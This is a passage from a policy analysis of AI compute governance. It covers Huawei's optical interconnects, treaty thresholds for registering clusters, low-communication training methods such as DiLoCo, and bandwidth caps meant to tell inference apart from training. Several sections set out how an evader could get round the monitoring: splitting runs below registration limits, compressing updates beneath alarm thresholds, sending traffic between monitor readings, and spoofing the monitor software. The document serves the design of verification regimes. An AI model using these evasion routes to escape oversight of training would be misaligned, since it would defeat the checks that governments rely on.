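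The newer system does need far fewer optical parts. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026), a Huawei press release, introduces Hi-ONE, an optical engine that sits close to the switch chip instead of plugging into the front of the switch. It has built-in lasers and no DSP. About 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 ordinary transceivers, as Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reports in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*. TechNode gives 40,000, but the higher figure fits the engines' capacity better:

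5,500 engines × 7.2 terabits per second ≈ 39,600

48,000 transceivers × 0.8 terabits per second = 38,400

Huawei says the saving is more than 550 kilowatts per system. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* compares Hi-ONE's capacity with that of a 6.4-terabit engine from the American chip company Broadcom. Judging by published specifications, at least, Huawei is close to the leaders in this part of the market.

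Other Chinese companies are building similar systems. At the July exhibition, Sugon showed a 100,000-chip cluster and Lenovo showed large linked systems, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

### Who supplies the parts

American companies lead in the chips that direct and clean up network traffic, while Chinese companies lead in assembling the optical modules:

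| Part | Leading suppliers | What Huawei uses |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom and Nvidia (US) | Its own |
| Network cards | Nvidia and Broadcom (US) | Its own |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US) | Modules without DSPs |
| DSPs | Broadcom and Marvell (US) | None in CloudMatrix 384's transceivers or in Hi-ONE |
| Lasers | Lumentum and Coherent (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | Supplier unclear |

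Huawei hardly needs separate network cards for its AI chips. Each Ascend die has a built-in connection for traffic to other systems, and one Huawei card per server handles storage and management.

The best market figures are for transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Innolight earned about 27% of data-centre module revenue in 2025, Coherent about 17% and Lumentum about 6%. It ranks Eoptolink third, while Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink ahead of Coherent. Chinese companies had around 60% of revenue and nearly two-thirds of units. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives a slightly lower Chinese share of 56%.

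These companies need American customers and parts. Counterpoint Research says the leading Chinese module makers get more than 90% of their revenue from the fastest modules from customers abroad, mainly US cloud companies. Those modules contain DSPs from Broadcom or Marvell and lasers from American or Japanese firms. A typical module in an American data centre may thus contain an American DSP and have been assembled by a Chinese company in Thailand, where Innolight and Eoptolink have built factories.

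### Controls in both directions

The most recent American proposals on optical parts concerned imports rather than exports. On 22 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks, as CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported. These companies include Huawei and ZTE. According to reports in early August, the FCC was also drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers.

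Such a ban would protect American networks from tampering but would not deny China computing power. Counterpoint Research expected it to hurt American cloud companies badly, because Western makers would need at least 12 to 24 months to replace the Chinese supply, and expensive AI chips would sit idle without modules. The FCC left transceivers out of the final rule it settled in September, according to Kwon Seo-a's (권서아) *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026).

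American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on processing power, so they don't cover switch chips, DSPs or lasers. Huawei is on the Entity List, but Innolight and its Chinese competitors still buy American parts.

China also has leverage further up the supply chain, because in February 2025 it began to require export licences for indium phosphide, a material that laser makers use for many high-speed optical chips. If the United States seriously tried to withhold lasers, China might respond by withholding indium phosphide.

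### Looking for a denial point

Withholding switch chips and network cards would have little effect on Huawei, which designs its own. It would have more effect on Chinese companies that run Nvidia chips on Nvidia networks, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3. But cutting those companies off would probably bring customers to Huawei, much as the HBM ban did for CXMT. Huawei has published the specifications of UnifiedBus, the protocol behind its scale-up network, and invited other companies to build products for it. Foreign controls can still affect Huawei's switches indirectly, because each CloudMatrix 384 needs 448 switch chips, and the controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can make.

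In transceivers, the dependence favours China. The United States can't deny China a product that Chinese companies make for most of the world.

A US ban on selling DSPs to Chinese module makers would do more damage to American AI companies than to Huawei, its intended target. Two American companies dominate the supply of DSPs, so a ban would disrupt the module trade at once. But most of the modules that use DSPs go to American data centres, and Huawei's designs don't use them.

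Lasers are the most plausible part to control. Every optical link needs a light source, whether or not it has a DSP, and Kwon reports that China still makes few of the most advanced optical components it needs. The few leading laser suppliers are in two allied countries. A control would have to block lasers meant for Huawei's systems but allow those that Chinese companies put into modules for export. This would be hard to enforce because lasers are tiny and the same factories may serve both markets.

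Huawei could also make up for slower lasers by using more of them, as it already does with its processors. The CloudMatrix 384's 400-gigabit modules are two generations behind the 1.6-terabit ones that suppliers began shipping in quantity in late 2025. By crediting "self-developed technologies", Huawei implied that it makes the lasers in Hi-ONE itself. If it does, a ban may already be too late.

Even a successful ban on network parts would achieve less than the ban on memory. Huawei can't finish a chip without enough HBM, but if it lacked optical links it could still build eight-chip servers and connect them more slowly. The loss of performance would depend on the model and the software, and the 2022 limit on link speed led Chinese engineers to find ways to reduce such losses.

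### Network parts as a source of information

Who makes the parts matters less for monitoring, because a government wouldn't be trying to keep them from anyone. It could estimate the size of a cluster from orders for optical modules. At 18 transceivers per chip, an order for 1.8 million would suggest a CloudMatrix installation of about 100,000 Ascends. That ratio would go out of date quickly, though. The Ascend 960 system needs only about 1.3 optical engines per chip for the links that Hi-ONE serves, instead of almost 12 ordinary modules.

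The layout of CloudMatrix 384 would help an inspector. All scale-up traffic between servers passes through the switches in four racks, so a small part of the data centre handles most of the traffic between chips. The inspector would also have to watch the separate network that carries traffic to other systems. Huawei designs the switches, so an inspector who distrusted the company could not rely on the switches' records and would need independent equipment on the links.

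## Registering clusters by memory as well as computing power

A government that wants to monitor AI chips rather than withhold them has to decide which clusters owners must register. The strictest threshold so far is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The original draft measured clusters by computing power alone. MIRI added a limit on memory in April 2026 because new training methods had made it easier to train a large model on many small clusters linked over the internet.

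No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. But a less ambitious register would need a similar definition and have the same problem.

### What the treaty would register

A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the total that Scher and colleagues give for training DeepSeek's V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

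Counting operations requires access to the chips, so the treaty would require every cluster above the limit to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each country would list the location, type, number and interconnects of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list at least every 90 days. Countries would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, although some might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

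The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 50% ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that speed, a run of 10²² operations takes about a week and one of 10²⁴ takes two years. An unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs easily but would be impractically slow for a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the limit. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding those below 100 could be quite difficult.

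Under a 2023 US executive order, BIS proposed requiring reports on clusters that exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and have links faster than 300 gigabits per second (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). That computing threshold is more than 6,000 times the treaty's limit.

A register also needs a rule about which chips count as one cluster, or an owner could divide a large cluster into smaller ones on paper. The treaty groups chips together if they share a site, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Three servers with eight H100s each would count as a single cluster of 24 if they stood in the same building.

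### The assumption behind 25 gigabits per second

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses a figure of 25 gigabits per second because links between AI servers are usually much faster, and almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower. The average American connection downloads at 0.31 gigabits per second and uploads at 0.057, while each of DeepSeek's network cards carried 400. The paper assumes that training a large model on chips joined only by slow links would be impractical.

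That assumption holds for ordinary training, with its exchange of gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if developers trained a model like V3 this way over home internet connections. With 671 billion weights, 32 bits per number and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days. The whole run has about 235,000 steps and would last around 5,000 years. The same calculation at the treaty's limit gives:

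2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 25 billion bits per second ≈ 29 minutes per step

29 minutes × 235,000 steps ≈ 13 years

The factor of 2 accounts for sending and receiving. Links at the limit would be far too slow for ordinary training, but low-communication training doesn't need to exchange data at every step.

### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

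1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, typically 500. The chips within a site still exchange data constantly over fast links.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives a list of the changes it made over the whole round.
4. The sites average their lists and use the result to update the shared model. The update also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which keeps the model moving in a consistent direction.

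The sites then begin the next round from the updated model. Each exchange transfers as much data as one in ordinary training but happens only once every 500 steps, so the total data transferred falls by a factor of 500.

Averaging worked in these experiments even though the copies drift apart during each round. In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of text and computing power. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

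The method also loses efficiency as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as one in a single data centre.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the demands on the network further. Sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data is in transit, and shrink each number they send to 4 bits. In a simulation, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept the chips busy 95% of the time, even for a model with 100 billion weights, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The models they actually trained had at most 4 billion weights and were similar in quality to models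 trained the ordinary way.

By these figures, sites could train a large model together with links at a fifth of the treaty's bandwidth limit or less.

### Covenant-72B

Startups soon tried these methods over the public internet. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers in several countries. Import AI (2024), a newsletter, called it the largest public run of its kind and noted that much AI policy assumes advanced training happens in a few large clusters.

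*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the training, and a blockchain system checked each contribution and paid for it. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of about 17 in each round.

Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then sent a heavily compressed list of changes. The compression divides the list into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

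Uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits, or 146 times less

The site records the changes it left out and adds them to the next round, so small changes aren't permanently lost. An exchange took about 70 seconds on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips were calculating about 94.5% of the time. Those speeds add up to about 2% of the treaty's bandwidth limit.

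Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers on standard tests:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (trillion tokens) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
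| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the other two. The models used different training data, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how much the slow links reduced quality. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and leading models were far better by 2026.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the treaty's limit. The run is therefore strong evidence that slow links no longer prevent training at a scale that matters to the treaty.

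Covenant-72B provides much less evidence about small sites, because every site that contributed to it would have needed to register even under MIRI's original definition. A B200 is nearly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight of them count as about 18 H100-equivalents.

### Adding a memory limit

The original treaty already covered sites that trained a model together over slow links, because it counted them as one cluster however far apart they were. But the connection was difficult to prove, because if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was linked to the others.

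Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to see how serious this gap was, and found that a well-funded developer could exceed the treaty's training limit using only clusters too small to register. The result depends on extrapolation, because most of the experiments behind the simulator's main settings used at most 16 sites and models with at most 16 billion weights. Covenant-72B later performed better than some of those settings assumed.

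Lowering the bandwidth limit would not have closed the gap, because to catch links as slow as Covenant-72B's, MIRI would have had to set it close to the speed of a good home connection. MIRI chose memory because in DiLoCo each site normally holds the whole model, along with the extra numbers that training requires. Douillard and colleagues put this at about 1,117 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. An owner can make up for slow chips by training for longer, but without enough memory has to train a smaller model or split it between sites.

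The amended definition covers any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes:

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

The old test was too lenient towards chips with a lot of memory for their speed. The main example is Nvidia's A100, which began shipping in 2020. Its larger version has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed, so an owner could have about three times as many before reaching the limit on computing power. The table gives the number of chips at which each test would require registration:

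| Chip | Memory | Speed relative to H100 | Computing-power test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 0.32 | 51 chips | 17 chips |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 17 chips | 17 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 1.3 | 13 chips | 6 chips |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 0.93 | 18 chips | 41 chips |

Fifty A100s have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, more than three times the new limit. The amendment changes nothing for the TPU v6e, which has little memory.

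MIRI estimated in April that the amendment would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. A month later, Rahman estimated a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and kept the estimate of five times as many sites. The later cost estimate is probably better because it comes with a fuller account of the method.

A 50% increase wouldn't stop a government or a rich company. The number of sites may matter more, because every site needs premises, deliveries and technicians, and any of the people involved might report it. Rahman rates the memory limit as moderately effective and recommends combining it with a register of individual chips, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would reward reports of export violations but not of secret training runs.

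The memory limit will become less useful if developers get better at splitting a model between distant sites. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a training run over the internet that split a model of about 100 billion weights this way, whereas INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had put a full copy at every site. Many researchers had thought splitting impractical because the sites must communicate constantly. Rahman's simulator allows for splitting, but in its estimates much of the computing power is wasted.

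### Does internet training threaten monitoring?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

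Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with training in data centres this decade. It considers very large runs of this kind technically feasible but expects their organisers to struggle to find enough chips. The largest active network it found had about 1/300th of the capacity of a leading data centre. Epoch AI also looked at two earlier projects that pooled computers online. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

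These findings are reassuring for a rule aimed only at the most advanced models, but much less so for MIRI's treaty, whose ban starts far below that level. Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of the ban's threshold, and at Epoch AI's growth rate a successor would pass it within months. Epoch AI also studied projects that operate in public and depend on volunteers or paid contributors, whereas a government training a model in secret could supply its own chips.

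Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue for calm on different grounds in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, because only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train a leading model, even if they spread the work across many sites. A government can track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers can share information about customers who rent large amounts of computing power from several providers at once. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) agree in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the number of chips still matters, since low-communication training changes how developers connect chips but doesn't reduce how many they need.

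This argument is strong for the large companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, averaging more than 800 megawatts each. Nobody could hide sites that large, and any of the proposed definitions would require them to be registered.

The argument is weaker for smaller runs. Under the treaty's assumptions, about 120 H100s in one place could complete a 10²⁴-operation run in 100 days. They would cost less than $4 million at 2025 prices, which far more than a dozen organisations could afford. Covenant-72B's participants also used ordinary connections, whereas Heim and Pilz expected a secret network to need large fibre-optic construction projects that outsiders would notice.

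Their advice to watch the buyers is still sound, because splitting a run wastes computing power and so requires more chips in total. A register of individual chips would be hard to evade for the same reason. Cluster limits alone have the same weakness that Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* identifies in rules for cloud providers. Evaders can use a published limit for each facility to work out how small to make each part of a run.

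### Who would have to register by accident

Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few people outside its target. Research workstations usually have four to eight chips, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit.

A single newer server with eight MI325Xs has 2,048 gigabytes of memory but only about 10.5 H100-equivalents of computing power, so it would need to be registered because of its memory alone. Chipmakers add memory largely to make inference faster, so the new test would fall heavily on organisations that run models without training them. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A hospital or university that ran two copies on its own premises would exceed the limit before storing any users' conversations in memory.

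Graphics cards are a less certain case. Rahman proposes counting only HBM, which would exempt studios that render films on cards with cheaper graphics memory. But the amended treaty refers to "accelerator memory", and its definition of an AI chip can include hardware that owners could convert to AI use. Read literally, the treaty would require a studio with 27 cards of 48 gigabytes each, or 1,296 gigabytes in total, to register.

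Counting only HBM would solve the studio's problem but leave out Huawei's Ascend 950PR, whose memory is probably not HBM. MIRI could instead count every type of DRAM, as BIS did in January 2026, and exempt chips with low memory bandwidth. But the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is slightly lower than that of the fastest graphics cards, so any cut-off low enough to cover the 950PR would also cover those cards.

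These accidental cases matter more because registration involves more than filling in a form. Under the treaty, the hospital would have to open its server room to inspectors or move the server to a declared data centre, which could be difficult if it had bought the server to keep patients' records on its own premises.

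## Bandwidth caps meant to allow inference and block training

A government can use a register to locate large clusters, but not to learn what their owners do with them. A company that says it only serves customers could be training a banned model on the same chips. A bandwidth cap is one proposed check. The operator divides its cluster into groups of chips and slows the links between groups so much that the cluster can still answer requests but can't train a large model in a reasonable time. The cap relies on copies of a model needing to exchange gradients during training but not during inference. Its purpose is verification rather than denial, since the operator keeps its chips and agrees to the limit.

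### From fixed sets to pods

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed selling AI chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast links to one another that can't easily be connected to other chips. Because the manufacturer would build in the restriction, the idea also suits exports. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends fixed sets and slowed links to stop foreign buyers from training models with military uses while still letting them run models. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could confirm how an operator has connected a cluster and limit the number of chips in it.

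*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the fixed set to chips already in data centres. The operator arranges the chips in pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything outside it. Each pod's outside connection runs through equipment with a physical switch, which allows either about 1 megabit per second or the usual 400 gigabits per second. A verifier can check the switch's position with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing the operator's code, data or model weights.

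Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 H100s, the number that held each copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. A pod of that size can serve a large model efficiently, but a much smaller one would restrict inference too. Eight H100s, for example, can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, so a government that wanted to limit the use of very large models could require pods of four.

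Bandwidth is less useful for identifying dangerous clusters. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for pausing large training runs, but consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to use as the trigger for a pause. A pod cap avoids part of that problem because the verifier sets the speed instead of judging what an existing network can do.

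### How much traffic training and inference need

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights. They assume that a training step takes ten seconds, and that each chip handles at most 10,000 tokens per second when serving users:

Gradient: 671 billion weights × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

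Training: 1.34 TB ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 134 GB/s in each direction

Inference: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training therefore needs more than 90,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. The inputs are rough, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap. Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 131 gigabytes per second for training and 85 kilobytes per second for serving users from a pod of 128 H100s.

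A pod would need about 15 days to send one full gradient for the 671-billion-weight model under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, and about three hours under a cap of 125 megabytes per second. Either cap would make ordinary training unworkable, because it requires an exchange every ten seconds or so.

The gap gives a verifier a lot of room to choose a cap, but the lower end of the range keeps rising. Scher and Thiergart proposed 125 kilobytes per second in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 newer chips at full speed would need more than ten times that, which also exceeds the 1-megabyte-per-second cap they tested on much smaller servers. Compressing the text would help, but a cap tight enough to block training would need regular revision as chips get faster.

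### How rarer exchanges weaken a cap

An evader can use DiLoCo, in which each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its changes. To allow for this, Scher and Thiergart assumed that an evader could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each update 100 times smaller, which would reduce the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B to about 13 megabytes per second. They then set their cap about 100 times below that, just above what inference needs.

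The table applies several low-communication methods to the 671-billion-weight model under three caps. The entries show how many times longer the training would take than with unlimited bandwidth:

| How the pods share updates | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient after every step | 1.1 million | 134,000 | 1,100 |
| All changes, every 500 steps | 2,100 | 270 | 2 |
| All changes as 4-bit numbers, every 500 steps | 540 | 67 | No delay |
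| Changes compressed as in Covenant-72B, every 30 steps | 490 | 61 | No delay |

For instance, 500 steps of ten seconds each take 83 minutes. At 125 megabytes per second, a pod needs about 45 minutes to send its changes as 4-bit numbers, so it can finish sending them while it works on the next 500 steps.

These figures are optimistic for the evader because they assume that computation fully overlaps with communication, that the combined update sent back to each pod is as small as the one it sent, and that compression and less frequent exchanges don't make the model worse. Covenant-72B was a much smaller run, so nobody knows whether its methods would work as well for a larger model across hundreds of pods. Still, low-communication training gets round the loosest cap almost completely, while the tighter caps continue to cause long delays.

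Even a tight cap could become less effective. Training under the 1-megabyte cap would take only about four times as long as normal if an evader could combine Covenant-72B's compression with 500 training steps between exchanges.

An evader might instead give each pod a few layers of a much deeper model, so that the pods send each other intermediate results rather than gradients. These results are much smaller than a full gradient, but every token produces them. Scher and Thiergart consider a chain of 128 pods where each token requires a 10-kilobyte transfer. At 125 kilobytes per second, the chain could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. Splitting a model this way is therefore a poor way to evade a tight cap, although future models might pass smaller results between layers.

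### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware in a project supervised by Scher and published in July 2026. They rented two servers from Microsoft Azure, each with two A100s, and connected them by a 100-gigabit link. Software on each server recorded the traffic and raised an alarm if it stayed above 1 megabyte per second or exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour.

They trained two small language models across the servers and, in separate runs, used other models to generate text, images and video:

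| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, with constant exchanges | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training with DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | Almost nothing, with bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Less than image generation |

Video generation stayed under the cap despite the large files, because the clips took so long to generate that the servers spent most of their time calculating. Images came closer to the cap, and one request every two seconds brought peak traffic to 70% of the limit. A production system would handle far more requests and need a higher cap.

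DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still set off the alarm. The monitor can therefore catch a simple version of DiLoCo, but the test doesn't show that it can catch a careful evader, who could compress the updates and send them slowly. For the 8-billion-weight model in this test, one update with Covenant-72B's compression would be about 220 megabytes and take less than four minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second. The evader could make nine such exchanges an hour without reaching either alarm threshold.

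The inference tests were also less demanding than real service. The text model fitted inside one server, so it barely needed the link. Commercial services often split a model across servers or send KV caches between them, and under a cap all that traffic would have to stay inside a pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production systems may behave differently. They did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

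The monitor was easy to fool. It ran as software on the prover's own machines, so an ordinary programmer could have made it report false numbers. It took readings only every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an evader could send traffic between readings. It also watched only the main network connection and the links inside each server, which left other routes out unmonitored.

A hard limit would solve the timing problem, because equipment that never passes more than 1 megabyte per second doesn't need to take readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with a processor on the network card. Together the two projects suggest that a limiter is fairly easy to build, but neither has shown how to make one that a hostile government can't tamper with.

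### Lucid Computing's looser cap

In August 2026, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposed a much higher cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, combined with two other restrictions. The company develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It has not yet built the system, but it plans to do so and have people try to break it.

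Lucid Computing bases its cap on the heaviest inference it expects from a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Text would need about 6 megabytes per second, including the overhead of encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could need up to 60 megabytes per second, and the cap allows twice that. A limit this high should rarely inconvenience an honest operator, but it would do little on its own to stop low-communication training.

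Blocking training depends mostly on the other two restrictions. The operator must size each pod's memory for the largest model that the rules allow it to serve. A router that both sides trust must send each incoming request to a random pod, so that one pod can't direct data to a particular pod.

In the company's main example, a rack serves a model with 6 trillion weights, and an evader wants to train one with 60 trillion. Training requires at least 8 bytes of memory per weight, or 480 terabytes for the larger model. A rack has about 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, including 13.5 terabytes of HBM, so a single copy would need at least 16 racks. DiLoCo relies on fast links within each copy, but here those links would run between pods, where bandwidth is capped.

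The resulting slowdown follows from how often data must cross from one pod to another. A chain of 16 pods has 15 connections, and in training each token crosses every connection twice:

30 crossings × about 8 kB, after fourfold compression ≈ 246 kB per token

125 MB/s ÷ 246 kB ≈ 510 tokens per second for each pod

Lucid Computing estimates that each pod could handle 12,000 tokens per second without a cap, so the cap alone makes training about 24 times slower. Random routing slows training by another factor of 16, because only one pod in 16 holds the layers that need a given result. Together, they slow training by a factor of more than 370, which the company rounds down to "at least 350". At 370, a run that would normally take 32,000 chips three months would take 720,000 chips about four years.

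These figures come from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude wrote for the company. They follow from its assumptions, some of which are doubtful. The appendix appears to use Nvidia's processing speed with sparsity, which is twice the speed for ordinary arithmetic. At the correct speed, the same cap would slow training by a factor of about 190. Inference would then need less bandwidth too, so a tighter cap could restore the original figure.

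The result also depends heavily on who assigns pods to routers. An operator who could put all the pods with the same layers behind one router would avoid the routing penalty, and the slowdown could fall to about 25. The appendix recommends that auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, an evader would need 30 to 70 hours to move its training data through the capped links.

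The size of the target model matters even more. By the same formula, training a model with 12 trillion weights, only twice as large as the one the pods serve, would be slowed by a factor of about 75. The cap would not slow training for a model small enough to fit in one pod, because that training doesn't use the connections between pods. At 8 bytes per weight, a rack's HBM could hold the training state for a model with about 1.7 trillion weights, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

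Lucid Computing says the cap and the router would prevent an operator from speeding up a training run by using many pods, though it doesn't claim they would stop training inside one pod. But the earlier table suggests that if Covenant-72B's methods work for a 671-billion-weight model, pods could share its updates at 125 megabytes per second with no delay. Random routing would be much less of an obstacle because every pod needs the same combined update. The design is therefore promising for deterring training of models far larger than today's, but weak for enforcing a limit near or below the size of the current leading models.

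### The sceptics and their critics

Sceptics doubt that any cap will remain effective for long. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*, which examines whether scattered European data centres could train a leading model together, finds that distributed training has "matured rapidly since 2023". Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that further advances could allow training below their limit. They argue that current methods still produce much more traffic than inference, and that a cap takes little enough effort to be worth having in the meantime. They estimate that one engineer could install a basic monitor in a few weeks.

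Training inside a single pod is already a problem for a strict treaty. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. If a pod has 128 H100s and training uses half their 8-bit speed, as the treaty assumes, then:

10²⁴ operations ÷ (128 × 1,980 trillion × 50%) ≈ 7.9 million seconds, or about three months

So an operator could complete a banned run in one pod without sending anything over the capped links. Smaller pods would slow the run but also make it harder to serve large models. A cap is much better suited to enforcing a limit 100 times higher, because the same pod would need about 25 years to reach it.

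Reinforcement learning is harder to block because generating answers during training looks like ordinary inference. An operator could generate the answers in capped pods, send the text out, and calculate the new weights in a smaller, hidden data centre. The cap would matter only when the new weights were sent back to the pods. At one byte per weight, a 671-billion-weight model would take about 90 minutes to reach each one at 125 megabytes per second, and about eight days at 1 megabyte per second. If the operator trained only 1% of the weights, those times would fall to under a minute and under two hours.

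Erasing the pods' memory at regular intervals would make this harder. The operator would wipe each pod, prove to the verifier that it had done so, and reload an approved model. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, a pod can receive only 86 gigabytes a day, so a daily wipe would prevent an evader from delivering a full set of new weights. It would not prevent small updates, and under the 125-megabyte-per-second cap a pod could receive 10.8 terabytes between wipes. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200 Blackwell system takes about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow. Without the disks, wiping one server would take about 43 minutes, or 3% of a day. Daily wipes are therefore practical only if operators keep disks out of the pods.

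A more basic objection is that the difference between training and inference may be the wrong thing to verify. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing how a cluster divides its computing power between the two would reveal little about whether its owner was secretly developing or using AI in forbidden ways. A bandwidth cap can't distinguish an approved model from a banned one that the operator trained elsewhere. This is a serious problem for an agreement about how countries use AI, but less so for one that only restricts the training of larger models.

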